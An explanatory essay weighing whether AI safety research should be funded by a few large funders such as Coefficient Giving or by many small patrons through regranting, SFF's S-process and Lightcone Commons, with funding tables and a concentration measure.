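# Should AI safety funding come from many small patrons or a few large ones?

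## Who pays for AI safety research, and what "few" and "many" mean

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, especially systems more capable than those people use now. Much of it is technical. Researchers look for ways to train a model to do what its developers and users intend, which they call alignment. They also try to understand a model's internal workings and test whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Other researchers study which laws, standards or treaties would lower the risk. Funders usually also count field-building as AI safety spending, meaning courses, fellowships and events that bring new people into the field.

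AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI pay their own safety teams out of revenue and investors' money. Universities do some of the work on government grants. Independent nonprofits and self-employed researchers do much of the rest, and they rely mostly on donations. They have little to sell. A safer way to train a model benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing, so no single customer has a reason to cover the cost. The most likely customers are also the AI companies, whose products the researchers often test and criticise. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy models in check, and Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, both rely on large grants. Most of the money for such grants comes through one organisation, Coefficient Giving, and people in the field disagree about whether many independent patrons would serve the research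 better.

Spending on AI safety research was about $9 million in 2017, and estimates for 2019 and 2020 range from $10 million to $50 million a year. By then Open Philanthropy had become the largest funder. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, began funding a second programme, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A third large source, the FTX Future Fund, gave roughly $32 million in 2022 before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety and SFF about $30 million. Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, then pulled far ahead. It reported in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026)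 that it had committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026.

### Sources, deciders and grant size

People who argue over "few" and "many" funders conflate three things: the number of funders, or patrons, whose money pays for the work; the number of grantmakers, who decide or recommend who gets the money, whether or not it is their own; and the size of each grant. One of these can change while the other two stay the same.

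Tallinn supplied all the money for the 2025 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), but twelve evaluators worked out where it should go. Under the S-process, each evaluator states how much an extra dollar to each applicant is worth, and software divides the money accordingly. Tallinn still decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants, ranging from $15,950 to about $2 million.

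The fund also practises regranting, which means giving individuals their own budgets to grant as they judge best. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's donors, counts around 40 such people at SFF, whom the fund calls Speculators. Each has roughly $400,000 to $500,000 to give away between rounds, about $20 million in all. These 40 people can each approve grants, but the fund had a single patron until 2026 and now has two. If both lost interest, all 40 budgets would be at risk.

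The opposite arrangement also exists, with more than one source of money but very few people choosing the grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), for example, pools money from several donors and has the equivalent of about one full-time staff member. Advice can have a similar effect. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* says the organisation's new name reflects its "growing multidonor orientation", and reports that in 2025 it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all its causes. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker there, wrote that Coefficient advises dozens of further AI safety funders, some with billions to give (Muehlhauser (2026), in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post). Each donor who joins on those terms adds a source of money, but the same staff still choose, or at least recommend,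 the grants.

A large staff also doesn't mean that many people weigh each grant. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grantmaking teams, but Coefficient's account of how it sped up says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

Grant size also varies widely. Coefficient's own grants run from $12,000 to $160 million. It gave BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for AI safety work, $25.6 million over three years, and in September 2026 it transferred its career grants programme to BlueDot, along with money to run it. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million in total, an average of about $7,000 each. A patron that makes large grants can therefore still fund hundreds of small awards if an intermediary divides the money.

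Manifund runs a regranting programme in which many people each control a small budget. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 22 regrantors who made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000 per grant. In August 2023, four regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, a new alignment organisation to which Coefficient gave its $160 million grant, its largest ever for AI safety. This account comes from Manifund's *regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), a fundraising appeal that picks out successes after the fact, so it is weak evidence that regrantors choose well. It does show that one project can need a few regrantors with small budgets early on and a very large patron later.

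### Who gave what in 2025 and 2026

The table sets out the thirteen funders that Manifund tracks, as of 1 November 2026. A dash means that Manifund gives no figure.

| Funder | Who stands behind it | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna, through Good Ventures | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | A nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0 | $250M |
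| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises, plus its own funds | $60M | — | $200M |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit, formerly Polaris Ventures | $30M | — | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors in several countries | — | — | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35M | 88 | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | $0 | 0 | $45M |
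| AISTOF | Several donors; founded by JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock portfolio manager | about $15M | — | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | Grants from others, including Coefficient | about $0 | about 0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German technology investor | — | — | about $10M |
| Manifund | Donors who use its platform | $6M | 144 | $8M |
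| Transformative AI Fund | Public and institutional donations | $1.2M | 20 | $4M |
| **Total** | | **about $566M** | | **about $1.85B** |

Several of these funders are new. Lightcone Commons began in July 2026 as a faster variant of SFF's method, and the GTR fund followed in September. The Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August after years as the usual place for individual researchers to seek small grants. The OpenAI Foundation made no AI safety grants before 2026.

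The single $160 million grant to Resolution is larger than what SFF, Lightcone Commons and AISTOF together expect to give in all of 2026.

### Measuring concentration

Counting rows would give thirteen funders, which says little when one of them supplies more than half the money. A better measure is the effective number of funders. Take each funder's share of the total, square it, add up the squares and divide one by the result:

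N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Ten funders of equal size each have a share of 0.1. The squares of their shares add up to 0.1, so N, the reciprocal of that sum, is 10. If one funder gives 90% and ten others give 1% each, there are eleven funders but N is only about 1.2, because squaring gives large shares much more weight.

In 2025 Coefficient's share was 409/566, or 72%, which squares to 0.522. The squared shares of the other seven funders with a figure for that year add 0.019, so N is 1/0.541, or about 1.85. In 2026, on the expected figures, Coefficient's share falls to 54%, which squares to 0.292. The OpenAI Foundation's squared share adds 0.018, Longview's adds 0.012 and the rest add 0.008 combined, so N rises to about 3.0.

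The field went from the equivalent of about two equal funders to about three in a year when total funding more than tripled. Coefficient's giving more than doubled, but its share fell because the others' giving grew faster.

As long as one funder provides 54% of the money, N cannot rise above 1/0.292, about 3.4, even if a thousand separate donors supply the rest. Adding small funders barely changes N. It would rise more if a new funder gave hundreds of millions, or if the largest funder gave money to others to distribute and we counted them as separate funders. Whether to count them separately depends on whether we care about where the money comes from or who decides how to spend it.

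Manifund calls these figures a rough summary and often best guesses. The least certain are those for the funders just below Coefficient, which raise N from two to three. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also covers biological defence and AI's effect on young people, but it had not published a list of them by November. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring material that it has since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit on its giving to all causes, including animal welfare. Without the OpenAI Foundation, Coefficient's share would be 62% and N about 2.4. If the four largest funders after Coefficient each gave half of what Manifund expects, N would be about 2.2. The move towards more funders in 2026 is probably real, but it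 depends on a few funders giving what they have promised.

Coefficient's figures are uncertain too. The $409 million for 2025 adds up two of its public grant lists, one for AI and one for global catastrophic risks. With Coefficient's narrower figure of $351 million, N for that year would be 2.0 instead of 1.85. For 2026, the same lists showed only about $287 million by Manifund's latest count, and they omitted the Resolution grant and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research. Some grants also cover several years (two for Redwood's and three for Epoch AI's $68 million), so a year's commitments exceed what the recipients will spend that year.

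Some dollars are counted twice because funders give to one another. Coefficient gives to BlueDot, and AISTOF gives through Manifund's platform. Manifund thinks this does not change the broad picture, which seems right given the amounts involved.

A larger gap in the table is money that never passes through a philanthropic funder, such as company spending on safety teams and government funding. One rough headcount estimate for 2023 put the cost of four companies' safety teams at $32 million a year, about what SFF gave, and Anthropic has since grown from some 164 employees to 5,300. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a pooled fund of over £27 million for alignment research, with several AI companies among its backers, and American agencies offer university groups awards of about $1.5 million. Including all this money would make the field look less concentrated. But for a small nonprofit that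 cannot draw on a company's payroll and does not qualify for a university grant, the table shows the relevant market.

### One patron behind several names

Counting funding vehicles also overstates how many separate fortunes pay for the work. In SFF's 2026 main round, the first with more than one patron, Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million of the $63.13 million recommended. Moskovitz, the main patron of Coefficient, therefore supplied 46% of a round that many applicants would think of as the alternative to Coefficient. Both men were also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons when it launched, with about $5 million from Moskovitz and up to $10 million from Tallinn. BlueDot also draws on money from Coefficient. A researcher with grants from Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons may therefore get most of that money from one patron.

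Moving those sums to Coefficient's row changes the overall measure very little. Moskovitz and Tuna's share rises from 54% to about 56%, and N drops from 3.0 to 2.9, because $34 million is small compared with a billion. The change matters more among smaller funders, where it halves the independent money in the best-known alternative.

By contrast, the table understates the number of sources behind Longview, Astralis and AISTOF, because each takes up one row but pools money from many donors. Splitting all three into countless tiny donors would raise N to only about 3.2.

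Twelve evaluators, two of them anonymous, made the recommendations for SFF's 2026 round, which included Moskovitz's money and was not run by Coefficient's staff. That is progress if the worry is that too few people judge proposals, but it does nothing to reduce the risk that one couple could change their minds.

Separate fortunes can also rise and fall together. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth is heavily exposed to the AI industry (Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Chen gives no figures, but parts of this are easy to believe. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz and Tuna invested early in Anthropic, and according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, a report for the Associated Press, they moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025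 so as not to profit from it personally. A crash in AI shares could therefore hurt several funders in the table at the same time. One commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, since safety funding would also be worth less if AI had stalled.

The next large change in the number of funding sources will probably come from Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. One per cent of that would match what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, or how soon, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Pollard reported that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, said in July that there was a great deal of room for other organisations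 and that "I do not expect us to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". If even a few of the co-founders funded AI safety and chose their own grantmakers, the effective number of funders could rise well above three, though much of the new money would depend on Anthropic's share price.

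## The case for a few large funders

People who want a few large funders to pay for most AI safety research argue that the work has outgrown small grants. Researchers need expensive computing power, salaries that can compete with those at AI companies, and several years of secure funding, and only a very rich funder can supply all of that. The same reasoning could justify one dominant foundation or several of similar size, and people who accept it disagree about which. Anthropic's co-founders will soon face this choice when they decide whether to give through Coefficient Giving or build something alongside it.

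### What a large funder can do

A foundation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year can pay specialists to follow one part of the field full time. Muehlhauser wrote in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient's staff have made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, seen the results, and have access to private information about grantees. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation itself funded largely by grants, adds that grantmakers can see the whole field and shape its strategy.

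Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes served as an SFF evaluator, doubted in the comments on Muehlhauser's post that the job needs so much expertise. SFF hires people who know the community, gives them a month or two, and lets them direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander reasoned that if this works, Coefficient could do the same, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop. Muehlhauser replied that he knew things about some SFF grantees that made him pessimistic about them. He also said that his team's new hires would probably spend most of their time spotting gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far more time and context than answering applications.

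Neither of them compared how the two funders' grants turned out. But the reply includes the substantial concession that a well-informed part-timer may do nearly as well as a specialist at topping up well-known organisations. The specialist's advantage is probably larger in deciding what is missing. Muehlhauser's list of missing projects includes a credible scorecard of AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. Coefficient closed one of its open calls for proposals to free up staff for this work, so researchers with their own ideas lost one way to apply.

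In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders to start AI safety organisations that do not yet exist. In Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, the staff in charge point out that aviation has certification authorities and incident investigators, and that finance has independent auditors, while AI had nothing similar until recently. They pay scouts and offer a bounty for referring a successful founder. Funding comes in three stages, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the programme:

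- $200,000 to $2 million to develop an idea over 9 to 18 months
- $2 million to $20 million to launch an organisation over 18 to 36 months
- $20 million to more than $200 million to scale it up

A founder can apply for first-stage funding before setting up a legal entity, and can ask for the next stage after three months if the work is going well. Small patrons can fund the first stage, as Manifund's regrantors did when they gave Timaeus $143,000. But they can't credibly promise the $20 million that might follow, and a researcher with a good job at an AI company may want to know that the later money is available before leaving.

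The $160 million grant to Resolution is the clearest case of something small donors could not have done. Resolution is a nonprofit, founded in June 2026 and led by Geoffrey Irving, whose researchers use AI systems to speed up mathematical and experimental work on alignment. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution explained that AI developers move fast because they have tight feedback loops and far more resources, and that it wants to match their pace with a critical mass of researchers working closely together. The money pays for computing power and for salaries well above what nonprofits and universities usually offer. Coefficient promised $108 million outright and made the other $52 million conditional on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient is the only funder for now, though Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources later.

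The grant equals 16% of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026, 64% of what the OpenAI Foundation expects to give, and 80% of what Longview does. Few funders would commit most of a year's budget to a group that is a few weeks old, so in practice a grant like this needs a funder that gives something like half a billion dollars a year or more. Several smaller funders could have combined, but agreeing on terms might have taken them longer than the six weeks between Resolution's first conversation and its answer. Five months is too short a time to tell whether the money was well spent.

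Speed is another advantage of size. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from its first conversation with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman to approve an initial $10 million for his institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

Large funders can also stay with a subject for years. Open Philanthropy reported in an older overview of its approach that showing interest in a cause, including a willingness to fund it, strongly affected which opportunities it found there. People have little reason to write ambitious proposals for a funder who may move on within a year. Some people who build tools for small donors accept part of this argument. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, a post by the team behind a public database of funding opportunities, says established funders are especially well suited to larger grants and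 repeat grantees. The team wants to serve the smaller projects and independent researchers whom those funders miss.

### Backing projects that will probably fail

A large foundation can also tolerate frequent failures. Holden Karnofsky, who at the time approved Open Philanthropy's grants together with Cari Tuna, compared two $1 million grants in *Hits-based giving* (2016). One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other would have a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Karnofsky counted them as equally promising because both would prevent 500 deaths on average. If the risky grant's chance of success were 15%, it would be the better one, even though it would still fail 85% of the time.

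Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy resembles venture capital, where a few enormous successes make up for many failures. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for research on crop yields that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution and saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick, a philanthropist advised by birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A funder who insisted on strong evidence, a high chance of success or the agreement of experts would probably have rejected both projects. Karnofsky therefore wanted funders to drop those requirements, study a field deeply, and ask how much good a project could do at best and how much damage at worst. He also wanted as few people as possible making each decision, because compromise among many people usually leads to defensible choices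 rather than extraordinary ones.

This argument supports large funders less than it seems to. If each grant has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* independent grants succeeds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one grant and about 90% for 22. A donor who can make only one such grant will probably see it fail, while a foundation that makes 50 can expect about five successes. But 50 donors who make one grant each can also expect about five successes between them. Size helps only if small donors avoid nine-to-one odds, or if promising projects need years of heavy support afterwards. Both seem plausible, and Tailwind's later stages are more or less meant to provide that support.

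But McCormick was one rich person with a good adviser, and what she did didn't require a foundation that dominated its field. Karnofsky also wrote that he felt more optimistic about "a world of individuals pursuing ideas that they're excited about" than one in which people first agree on what to pursue. Supporters of many small patrons could make the same argument.

Karnofsky admitted that nobody knows how many failures there were for each success in the examples. But he argued that only a few prominent philanthropists worked on such things, so the successes do not come from a huge pool. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, one reader proposed counting the successes among Open Philanthropy's own grants. A count would be more informative than the history. It would also have to account for any harm the grants did, which Karnofsky's hypothetical example leaves out by assuming that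 a failed grant does nothing. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post thought Open Philanthropy's old grant to OpenAI looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight.

### Buffett's pledge and his change of course

Warren Buffett's gift to the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation is this camp's best-known model. In 2006 he decided to give away most of his fortune and send five-sixths of the gift to the foundation instead of building a large one of his own. According to *Buffett to give away billions* (2006), he told *Fortune* that the Gates Foundation was "already scaled-up" and would not have to go through the hard work of growing. He also thought that Bill and Melinda Gates were better at philanthropy than he was. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Warren Buffett Has Given $50.7 Billion Toward Historic Multibillion-Dollar Pledges* (2023), the foundation would receive 5% of the promised shares each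 year, as long as Bill or Melinda remained alive and active in running it. Each year it had to spend the value of the previous year's gift on top of 5% of its own assets.

Buffett's gift brought charities a great deal of money without the cost of a second bureaucracy, and experts in philanthropy praised him for it. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Chronicle that he wished more donors had done the same. He also said that because of the gift, the foundation had to expand its bureaucracy and its ambitions to spend sums that no foundation had ever spent regularly.

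The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gates Foundation's New Money Brings Challenges* (2006) reported critics' complaints that the foundation's size discouraged other donors and put power in too few hands. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Buffett and Gates, Audacious Servants* gave the standard reply that, even with Buffett's billions, Gates would account for only 1% of American charitable giving, although smaller donors in global health had reason to worry about being dwarfed. That defence applies poorly to AI safety, which is closer to the global health case because Coefficient alone expects to supply more than half of the philanthropic money.

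The arrangement lasted nearly twenty years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*, noted that Buffett had called the 2006 pledge "irrevocable". Buffett left the foundation's board in 2021 and announced in 2024 that it would get nothing from his estate. In March 2026, after the US Justice Department released documents about Gates's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, Buffett declined to commit to further gifts. In July he gave the foundation nothing, having given it $4.6 billion the year before. He gave nearly $6 billion to four foundations connected to his family instead, with three-quarters of the money going to one of them.

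Buffett said that his three children were ready to take charge of the money and that he worried about "keeping your marbles" at 95, according to Fox Business' *Warren Buffett excludes Gates Foundation from his annual donations of Berkshire stock*. He did not say that he had changed his mind about concentration, and he said he had found nothing in Gates's conduct beyond what he could imagine doing himself. So the episode is poor evidence that a single giant foundation makes bad grants, and better evidence that a pledge, whatever the donor calls it, depends on the donor's health, family and friendships. The Gates Foundation can absorb the loss because Gates has also committed $200 billion to carry it through to its planned closure in 2045, but Coefficient relies far more heavily on one couple.

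### One dominant funder or several peers

Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, thinks that Buffett should have founded a rival. In his July 2026 essay *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, he asked readers to choose between two versions of 2027 with the same total funding. In one, Coefficient has doubled in size, and in the other, a second organisation of Coefficient's current size has joined it. On Manifund's expected figures for 2026, the first would cut the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 2.0, and the second would raise it to 3.8.

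Lewars compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Lewars is less concerned with the number of funders than with whether another could become a grantee's main funder if the current one withdrew, and for many of Coefficient's grantees none could. Lewars writes that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. Manifund's expected figures for 2026 roughly support this, except that they put the OpenAI Foundation at a quarter of Coefficient's size and Longview at a fifth.

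Lewars thinks that when one funder dominates, its blind spots, or even those of a single programme officer, become blind spots of the whole field. Smaller funders tend to follow the dominant funder's view of which causes and organisations to consider. Grantees also plan around it, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think. Lewars also expects that a scandal or crash at the dominant funder would hurt everyone, as the collapse of FTX did even though its foundation supplied a much smaller share of the money.

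Lewars also doubts that one body can handle grants of every size, because a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant call for different timelines, checks and tolerance for risk. The evidence is mostly from global health, where small organisations that apply to GiveWell have reported long delays. The evidence from AI safety is mixed. Coefficient has handed its career grants to BlueDot, which suggests that Coefficient's staff agree with Lewars about the smallest awards, but Project Tailwind covers a thousandfold range of grant sizes in one programme.

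The supposed limit on growth is the weakest part of the argument, at least for AI safety. Lewars is sceptical that any large organisation can more than double in a year. Coefficient gave over $1 billion across all its causes in 2025 and GiveWell gave $418 million, so doubling would cap the two at about $2.8 billion. Money from AI fortunes could far exceed $7 billion within two years, and the rest would sit unspent. But Coefficient's commitments to AI safety more than doubled in 2025 and are on track to nearly triple in 2026. Doubling twice would also take the pair to $5.7 billion in two years, which is not so far from the figure that Lewars calls implausible.

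A large funder can also expand its giving by passing money to another grantmaker. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a forum post, describes a gift made in the same month as the essay that was about as large as everything GiveWell expected to grant that year. Lewars would say that this shows how concentrated funding is, since the essay treats GiveWell as nearly an extension of Coefficient. A dominant funder can move money quickly this way, but the funding stays just as concentrated.

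Almost all the objections on record come from Lewars. The only comment under the essay on 23 July 2026 was a thank-you. Lewars grants that new foundations would probably poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones, and would add little variety if they hired people who already think alike. Lewars replies that there is talent elsewhere, such as the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. That may be true for global health, but few aid workers can judge a proposal on the internal workings of language models.

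Lewars also accepts that new funders would make worse grants at first, lose economies of scale and sometimes fund the same work twice, but considers these short-term losses worth the long-term gain. That trade-off is worse the sooner transformative AI arrives. Coefficient's leaders think it may arrive within a few years, and if it does, a foundation that needs five years to become competent would be too late. A new foundation that hired competent people quickly could still help, because Coefficient says its own main constraint is staff time.

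The objection Lewars takes most seriously is the unilateralist's curse, because each additional funder gives a harmful project another chance to find a backer. Lewars answers that this is an argument against hundreds of funders, not against a handful who consult each other, and expects fewer than fifteen peers. Lewars does not favor small patrons, and suggests that small funds should grow or merge. Under the same rough rule, which Lewars does not present as a developed model, spreading money out becomes defensible at hundreds of millions of dollars a year and essential at billions.

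That rule fits the Resolution figures fairly well. Most of what a large funder can do, including paying specialists, committing for years and making nine-figure grants, seems to need hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and nobody has shown that it needs billions. If so, several funders of that size could keep nearly all the benefits of scale. But Lewars runs Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory firm for major donors, and manages a global health fund of about $3 million a year, and both stand to gain if donors look beyond Coefficient and GiveWell. Lewars discloses this interest and tells readers to discount the advice accordingly.

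### The largest funder's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving itself does not defend being the only large funder. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), its staff wrote that they could typically recommend to outside donors grants that they believed were 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. Good Ventures funds the best projects it can find first, and the comparison is with the last and least valuable dollar it spends, so the claim doesn't mean that outside donors do better than Good Ventures on average.

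Outside donors can do more good than that last dollar if good projects remain that Good Ventures will not or should not fund. Some conservative AI policy groups may not suit Good Ventures, for example. A group that lobbies European governments gains credibility from European donors, as a right-of-centre group does from right-of-centre donors. Coefficient also admits it was slow to see that technical safety work was becoming more valuable as AI improved, and credits AISTOF with funding some of it earlier.

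Matching can raise the figure further. Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so a dollar from another donor lets them accept roughly one more dollar from Good Ventures. Suppose Good Ventures' marginal dollar does 1 unit of good and a dollar to the grantee does *v* units. The outside dollar does *v* units directly. It also moves a Good Ventures dollar from a use worth 1 to a use worth *v*, which adds *v* − 1, for a total of 2*v* − 1. The outside donor therefore gets a return of 2 from a project 1.5 times as good as the marginal grant, and a return of 5 from a project 3 times as good. These returns cover Coefficient's whole range without requiring spectacular overlooked projects. Matching has this effect only where a grantee would otherwise turn down Good Ventures' money for lack of other donors.

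Coefficient's remaining reason, that the field gets far too little money overall, does not support the multiple, because a shortage makes every donor's dollar more valuable, including Good Ventures' own. Coefficient estimates that climate philanthropy received about twenty times as much.

The claim could well be true, but Coefficient published no calculation behind it and has a stake in donors believing it. Its partnerships team advises people who give at least $250,000 a year to AI safety, and the post ends by inviting more of them to get in touch. But an organisation that only wanted to look good would be unlikely to announce that its main patron's last dollars do a fraction of the good that other people's could. The multiple has probably fallen since, because funders other than Coefficient gave about $157 million in 2025 and expect to give about $850 million in 2026, and they had most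 reason to start with the projects that Good Ventures had to leave to others.

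## The case for many small patrons, and how they pool decisions

Coefficient's staff admit that there are still good projects that Good Ventures will not or should not fund. People who want many small patrons think that a lot of these projects are small and new, and that the people who know about them are scattered across the field. For example, a PhD supervisor may know which student has an idea worth six months' pay, but a programme officer at a foundation probably doesn't, and has little reason to spend a week finding out just to make a $20,000 grant.

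Oliver Habryka set out much of this case in July 2026, at the launch of Lightcone Commons, a platform on which donors share applications, advice and costs. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, and has helped to choose grants at several funds. In Habryka's view, many of the most effective grants are small. Facts about applicants are spread across the internet, applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves, and it is often hard to tell how much more money an organisation could use. Rich donors who can't solve these problems tend to ask relatives or old friends to manage their giving. Others set up foundations, whose staff may want different things from the donor and rarely include the best judges of grants. Habryka thinks the vast majority of philanthropists who try to give away many millions do it badly.

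Habryka offered no figures for these claims, and charges a fee for the remedy. Still, Timaeus fits the argument. Four regrantors got it started, and in the same half-year the evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recommended another $426,000 for it. People who knew the founders took the early risk, and a better-funded group followed. A fair test would also count that year's small grants that led nowhere.

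### Several chances to hear yes

Separate patrons can also back ideas that a committee would refuse. Suppose that an unusual proposal appeals to one grantmaker in five and that grantmakers judge independently. A committee of three that votes by majority will approve it about 10% of the time. If the same three people each had a budget, the chance that at least one would fund it is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With ten separate budgets, the chance is 89%.

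Grantmakers in AI safety read the same forums and talk to one another, so adding patrons must raise a project's chance of funding by less than it would if patrons decided independently. More patrons also make bad ideas more likely to be funded, so the case for many patrons holds only if the extra projects are good on average.

Some refusals have little to do with quality. ACX Grants, Scott Alexander's programme, supports many kinds of projects and funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), many of the others had great ideas but lost out because there were conflicts of interest, money was short, or reviewers couldn't look into them deeply enough. The database grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million in a round that closed in July 2026. Manifund, which houses it, reports that reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications and that the money covered 33. So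 at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round.

People looking for grants often have to approach dozens of funders one by one and reframe the project for each. Lightcone Commons puts the average wait for a charitable grant at more than six months. It offers a single application with four required parts, which every funder, evaluator and direct grantor on the platform can read by default, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*. For its first round, the platform also imported live applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund. Specialised funds can share the same pool of applications. For example, anyone who applies to the Epistemics Fund, which the nonprofit Ought sponsors, also enters the standard round, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*.

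Applying to a second patron helps only if that patron judges the work differently, and there is some evidence that patrons do. In 2023 SFF's round served two funders, Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk that Tallinn had co-founded. Both could draw on the same evaluations, but the institute gave $365,000 to The Future Society, a policy group, while Tallinn gave it $11,000. Tallinn gave $893,000 to the Center for AI Safety through the round, and the institute gave it nothing.

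Today's smaller funders also have different priorities. Astralis looks for groups in Europe and Asia, including China. Macroscopic funds work on the welfare of AI systems and on cooperation between them, and Tallinn wants limits on AI such as off-switches and data-centre certification. SFF funds some work outside AI safety. It gave about $29 million of its 2025 funding to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and smaller sums to subjects such as fertility and longevity.

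### One person, one budget

Regranting is the simplest way to use scattered knowledge. On Manifund, donors can give to a project directly or add to the budget of a regrantor they trust. Researchers post their proposals in public, and a regrantor can fund one without anyone else's agreement, sometimes within days. From January to the start of November 2026, Manifund moved about $7 million to some 167 projects with the equivalent of two full-time staff. AISTOF made $2.77 million of grants through its Manifund account in that time, so individual regrantors probably accounted for much less than the total. One regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, leads a variant called the Falcon Fund, which invites proposals for $25,000 to $150,000 and aims to decide within a week.

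SFF's 40 or so Speculators have similar freedom, but the fund connects their choices to a later group decision. When a Speculator approves a Speculation Grant, the applicant gets the money without waiting for the next main round. In that round, SFF's evaluators decide how much the project should get in total. If their figure is higher than the Speculation Grant, SFF pays the difference, and if it is lower, the project keeps the full grant. In 2023 the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group, kept $70,000 although the evaluators' figure was $4,000.

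Tallinn and the Speculators together gave $2.51 million more in that round than the evaluators would have. About $0.8 million of that was one grant Tallinn made personally to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The other $1.7 million or so, out of $21.29 million distributed in all, went out only because individual Speculators could act alone. Knowing how those grants turned out compared with the rest would be useful.

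A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the next round. More than 95% of the applications that SFF evaluated in past rounds had received such a grant, so in practice getting evaluated mostly depends on persuading one of the 40 Speculators. SFF has raised the Speculators' combined budget fivefold since the programme began.

Lightcone Commons has a similar scheme, in which a funder gives a budget to an invited "direct grantor". If the grantor pays a project $10,000 today, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. A grantor never runs out of money if each round allocates at least as much to their projects as they paid. If only 80% comes back each time, a budget of $100,000 shrinks to about $41,000 after four rounds. Funders can top up grantors whose choices later look very good, and partly repay them for near misses.

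This gives funders some feedback on a grantor's judgement long before research results arrive. But the feedback is only other people's opinion, and a grantor who wants to keep a budget has a reason to guess what the evaluators will like instead of giving the different view funders wanted from asking separately.

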